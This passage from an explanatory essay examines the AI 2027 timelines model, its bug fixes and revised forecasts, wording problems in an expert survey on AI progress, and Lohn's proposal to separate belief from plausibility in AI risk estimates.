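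titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, so the data could not settle which was right, yet one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The project now thinks, on conceptual grounds, that it should have given the superexponential curve more weight. Lifland estimated from his own coding experience how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets, and his answers implied about 7 percent for tasks of hours to weeks and 30 percent for tasks of weeks to years. The project's next model uses a median of 8 percent for all task lengths.

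### What the corrections changed

The most consequential error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters assumed a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, their code took the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the part of each multiplier above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. titotal noticed the problem by extending the curve back to 2022, where it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, meaning that AI tools were slowing researchers down.

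Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the project's own, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

The AI 2027 project also apologised for a widely shared graph. Two people involved in the project had used it to argue that new AI systems were keeping to the forecast, but its curve did not come from the model, and the code that drew the curve had a separate bug. The project maintains that the model's actual central path was lower than this curve in 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger support for the forecast.

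titotal made mistakes too, and withdrew a charge that the write-up had left out one of the model's inputs. The related complaint was sound. The second method had a fitted benchmark curve in its description, but the simulation never used it, because the forecasters had typed in dates of their own. The project has since made this clearer.

Its forecasts have moved several times since then. The milestones in the table differ somewhat, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

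| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027, with Lifland's inputs |
| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, previously late 2029 |
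| November 2026 | AI that a company would keep over the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, for all the forecasters |

The third and fourth rows come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the forecasters saw "huge weaknesses" in their original method (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). One was that people disagree about the superexponential curve in ways that lead to vastly different predictions. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

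The last row rests mainly on a new estimate from METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The estimate is very uncertain, however, and no figure from 1.3 to 3 times would surprise METR. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Other people changed their forecasts too, though *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also found many sceptics.

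### Was the model worth publishing?

If AI does replace the best human researchers in 2027, the scenario's date will have been right, but that will not show that the 2025 calculation was sound. The corrected version of that calculation gave only a 30 percent chance of a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, by the end of 2027, and the forecasters returned to the 2027 date because of evidence that did not exist when they built the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

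titotal's main objection was to people who base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good fit to past data. The AI Futures Project answers that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that it will not transform the profession soon, and a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Whether the corrections matter depends on the person's threshold. A student who would skip law school only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 40 percent should have changed plans when it fell from 55 to 30. A student with a threshold of 10 percent had no reason to.

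A commenter objected that if forecasters choose the shape of a curve and most of its inputs by judgment, the output mostly reflects what they already believed. Lifland partly accepted this, but said that building the model had changed his and Kokotajlo's forecast dates.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks that the way to get a critique as good as titotal's is to post a wrong answer at length. That seems right about the code, since nobody can check a hunch for bugs if it is kept private. But finding the problems still took a determined reader. Hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication, and one blogger who had been through the simulation writes in *The practical value of flawed models* that the curve looked suspicious but that the full extent of its oddity had gone unnoticed.

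The presentation of AI 2027 is harder to defend. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025, the project added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. By then, far more people had seen the year in the title than will ever see the note. Bostrom's 97 percent can similarly be quoted without its assumptions.

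Errors of this size are common in the field. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting some key inputs in an influential earlier model by Tom Davidson would move its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. By contrast, titotal's correction led to a later date.

### The same question in different words

A model's inputs can also go wrong before anyone builds the model, when people answer survey questions. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

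A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make songs as good as a major label's. Respondents who expected less could only choose "slow". One of the report's authors replied that respondents were asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, but agreed that the published summary should have included the words "best matching".

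The critic then noticed a more serious problem. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a share of votes rather than a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23 percent of the panel will pick "rapid". Another sees a 23 percent chance of a world so transformed that everybody picks "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. If the second expert reports the average share, both answer 23 percent, although the first sees no chance of a clearly rapid world. If the second expert reports the most likely share instead, they answer zero.

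The institute asked the question this way so that it could score the forecasts against a later vote. By early December, after titotal had also raised the issue, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a probability for a decision model.

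In an earlier survey by the same institute, the format changed the answer far more. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Ann would delay if she used the first figure in her equation and proceed if she used the second.

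The survey changed both the format and the examples, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. The author who defended the newer survey sees the result as a special difficulty with very small probabilities rather than proof that wording always matters this much. That distinction is fair for most forecasts, but many sceptics give AI risk a very small probability. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters had more practice with such numbers than most people, which may partly protect them from this difficulty.

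### Belief and plausibility

Even when a question is carefully worded, people have to express what they know and what they don't know in the same number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating the two. Lohn starts from a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

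- The belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far.

For AI risk, an expert would divide a total of 1 among three quantities, which are certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

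| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts in the table would report a 25 percent risk, though the first thinks the evidence is complete and the second has hardly any. Lohn shows that the concerned forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, who gave a probability of 25 percent, could have had the same belief in catastrophe as the sceptical ones, who gave 0.1 percent. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. We don't know whether their beliefs were the same, because nobody asked them.

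The probability column divides C by C + N, which assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. Splitting the unknown part equally instead would give 50 percent for the second expert and 42 percent for the die.

Lohn warns that belief and plausibility can fail as lower and upper bounds on the probability when experts contradict each other. Combining the experts' views also requires choices that change the result. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If their remaining confidence is treated as ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent and the plausibility is 100 percent. If it is treated as confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both measures, while another gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Carlsmith's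 reviewers had all read the same report, so Lohn's other method, which looks for a consensus instead of adding up evidence, would suit them better.

Even if the two numbers do work as bounds, they may be too far apart to settle Ann's choice. If they are 5 and 20 percent, she can choose delay with confidence, because both are above her threshold of 3.9 percent. But if they are 0.1 and 99.7 percent, proceeding is slightly better at the lower bound (0.999 against 0.980) and far worse at the upper one (0.003 against 0.491), and she cannot calculate an expected value without deciding where in between the risk lies. She could choose the option with the better worst case, which is delay. But by that rule she would accept a delay that lost 99 percent of the value of a good future, because nobody could rule the catastrophe out.

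Lohn would have policymakers still ask for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. Ann could then choose with the probability and treat a wide gap as a reason to look for more evidence before she commits herself. Lohn also expects that high plausibility figures may push governments towards more aggressive action. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the action's drawbacks, which neither measure includes.

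### Has any decision changed?

There is very little evidence that formal models of AI risk have influenced governments or companies. No documented case has come to light of a government or company changing a decision because of such a model.

The evidence on how AI 2027 was used is mostly about its audience. Besides the visits to its website, the AI Futures Project reported giving talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. titotal wrote that they had seen people base life decisions on the scenario, but gave no examples. One commenter worried that the scenario would influence governments badly by helping those who want a more confrontational policy towards China.

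Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run comes closest to being a decision influenced by such a model, but the published estimates of its effect came after the announcement. Open Philanthropy evidently wanted the answers from Carlsmith's reviewers and the adversarial collaboration, but neither project identifies a grant that the foundation made or refused as a result.

Some influence may be invisible, because officials and executives rarely explain which argument convinced them. People who already favour a pause can also cite whichever model supports their view. The oil-platform model's influence on California's law was much easier to trace. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that publishes the model behind a rule and states what it would have done without the model.
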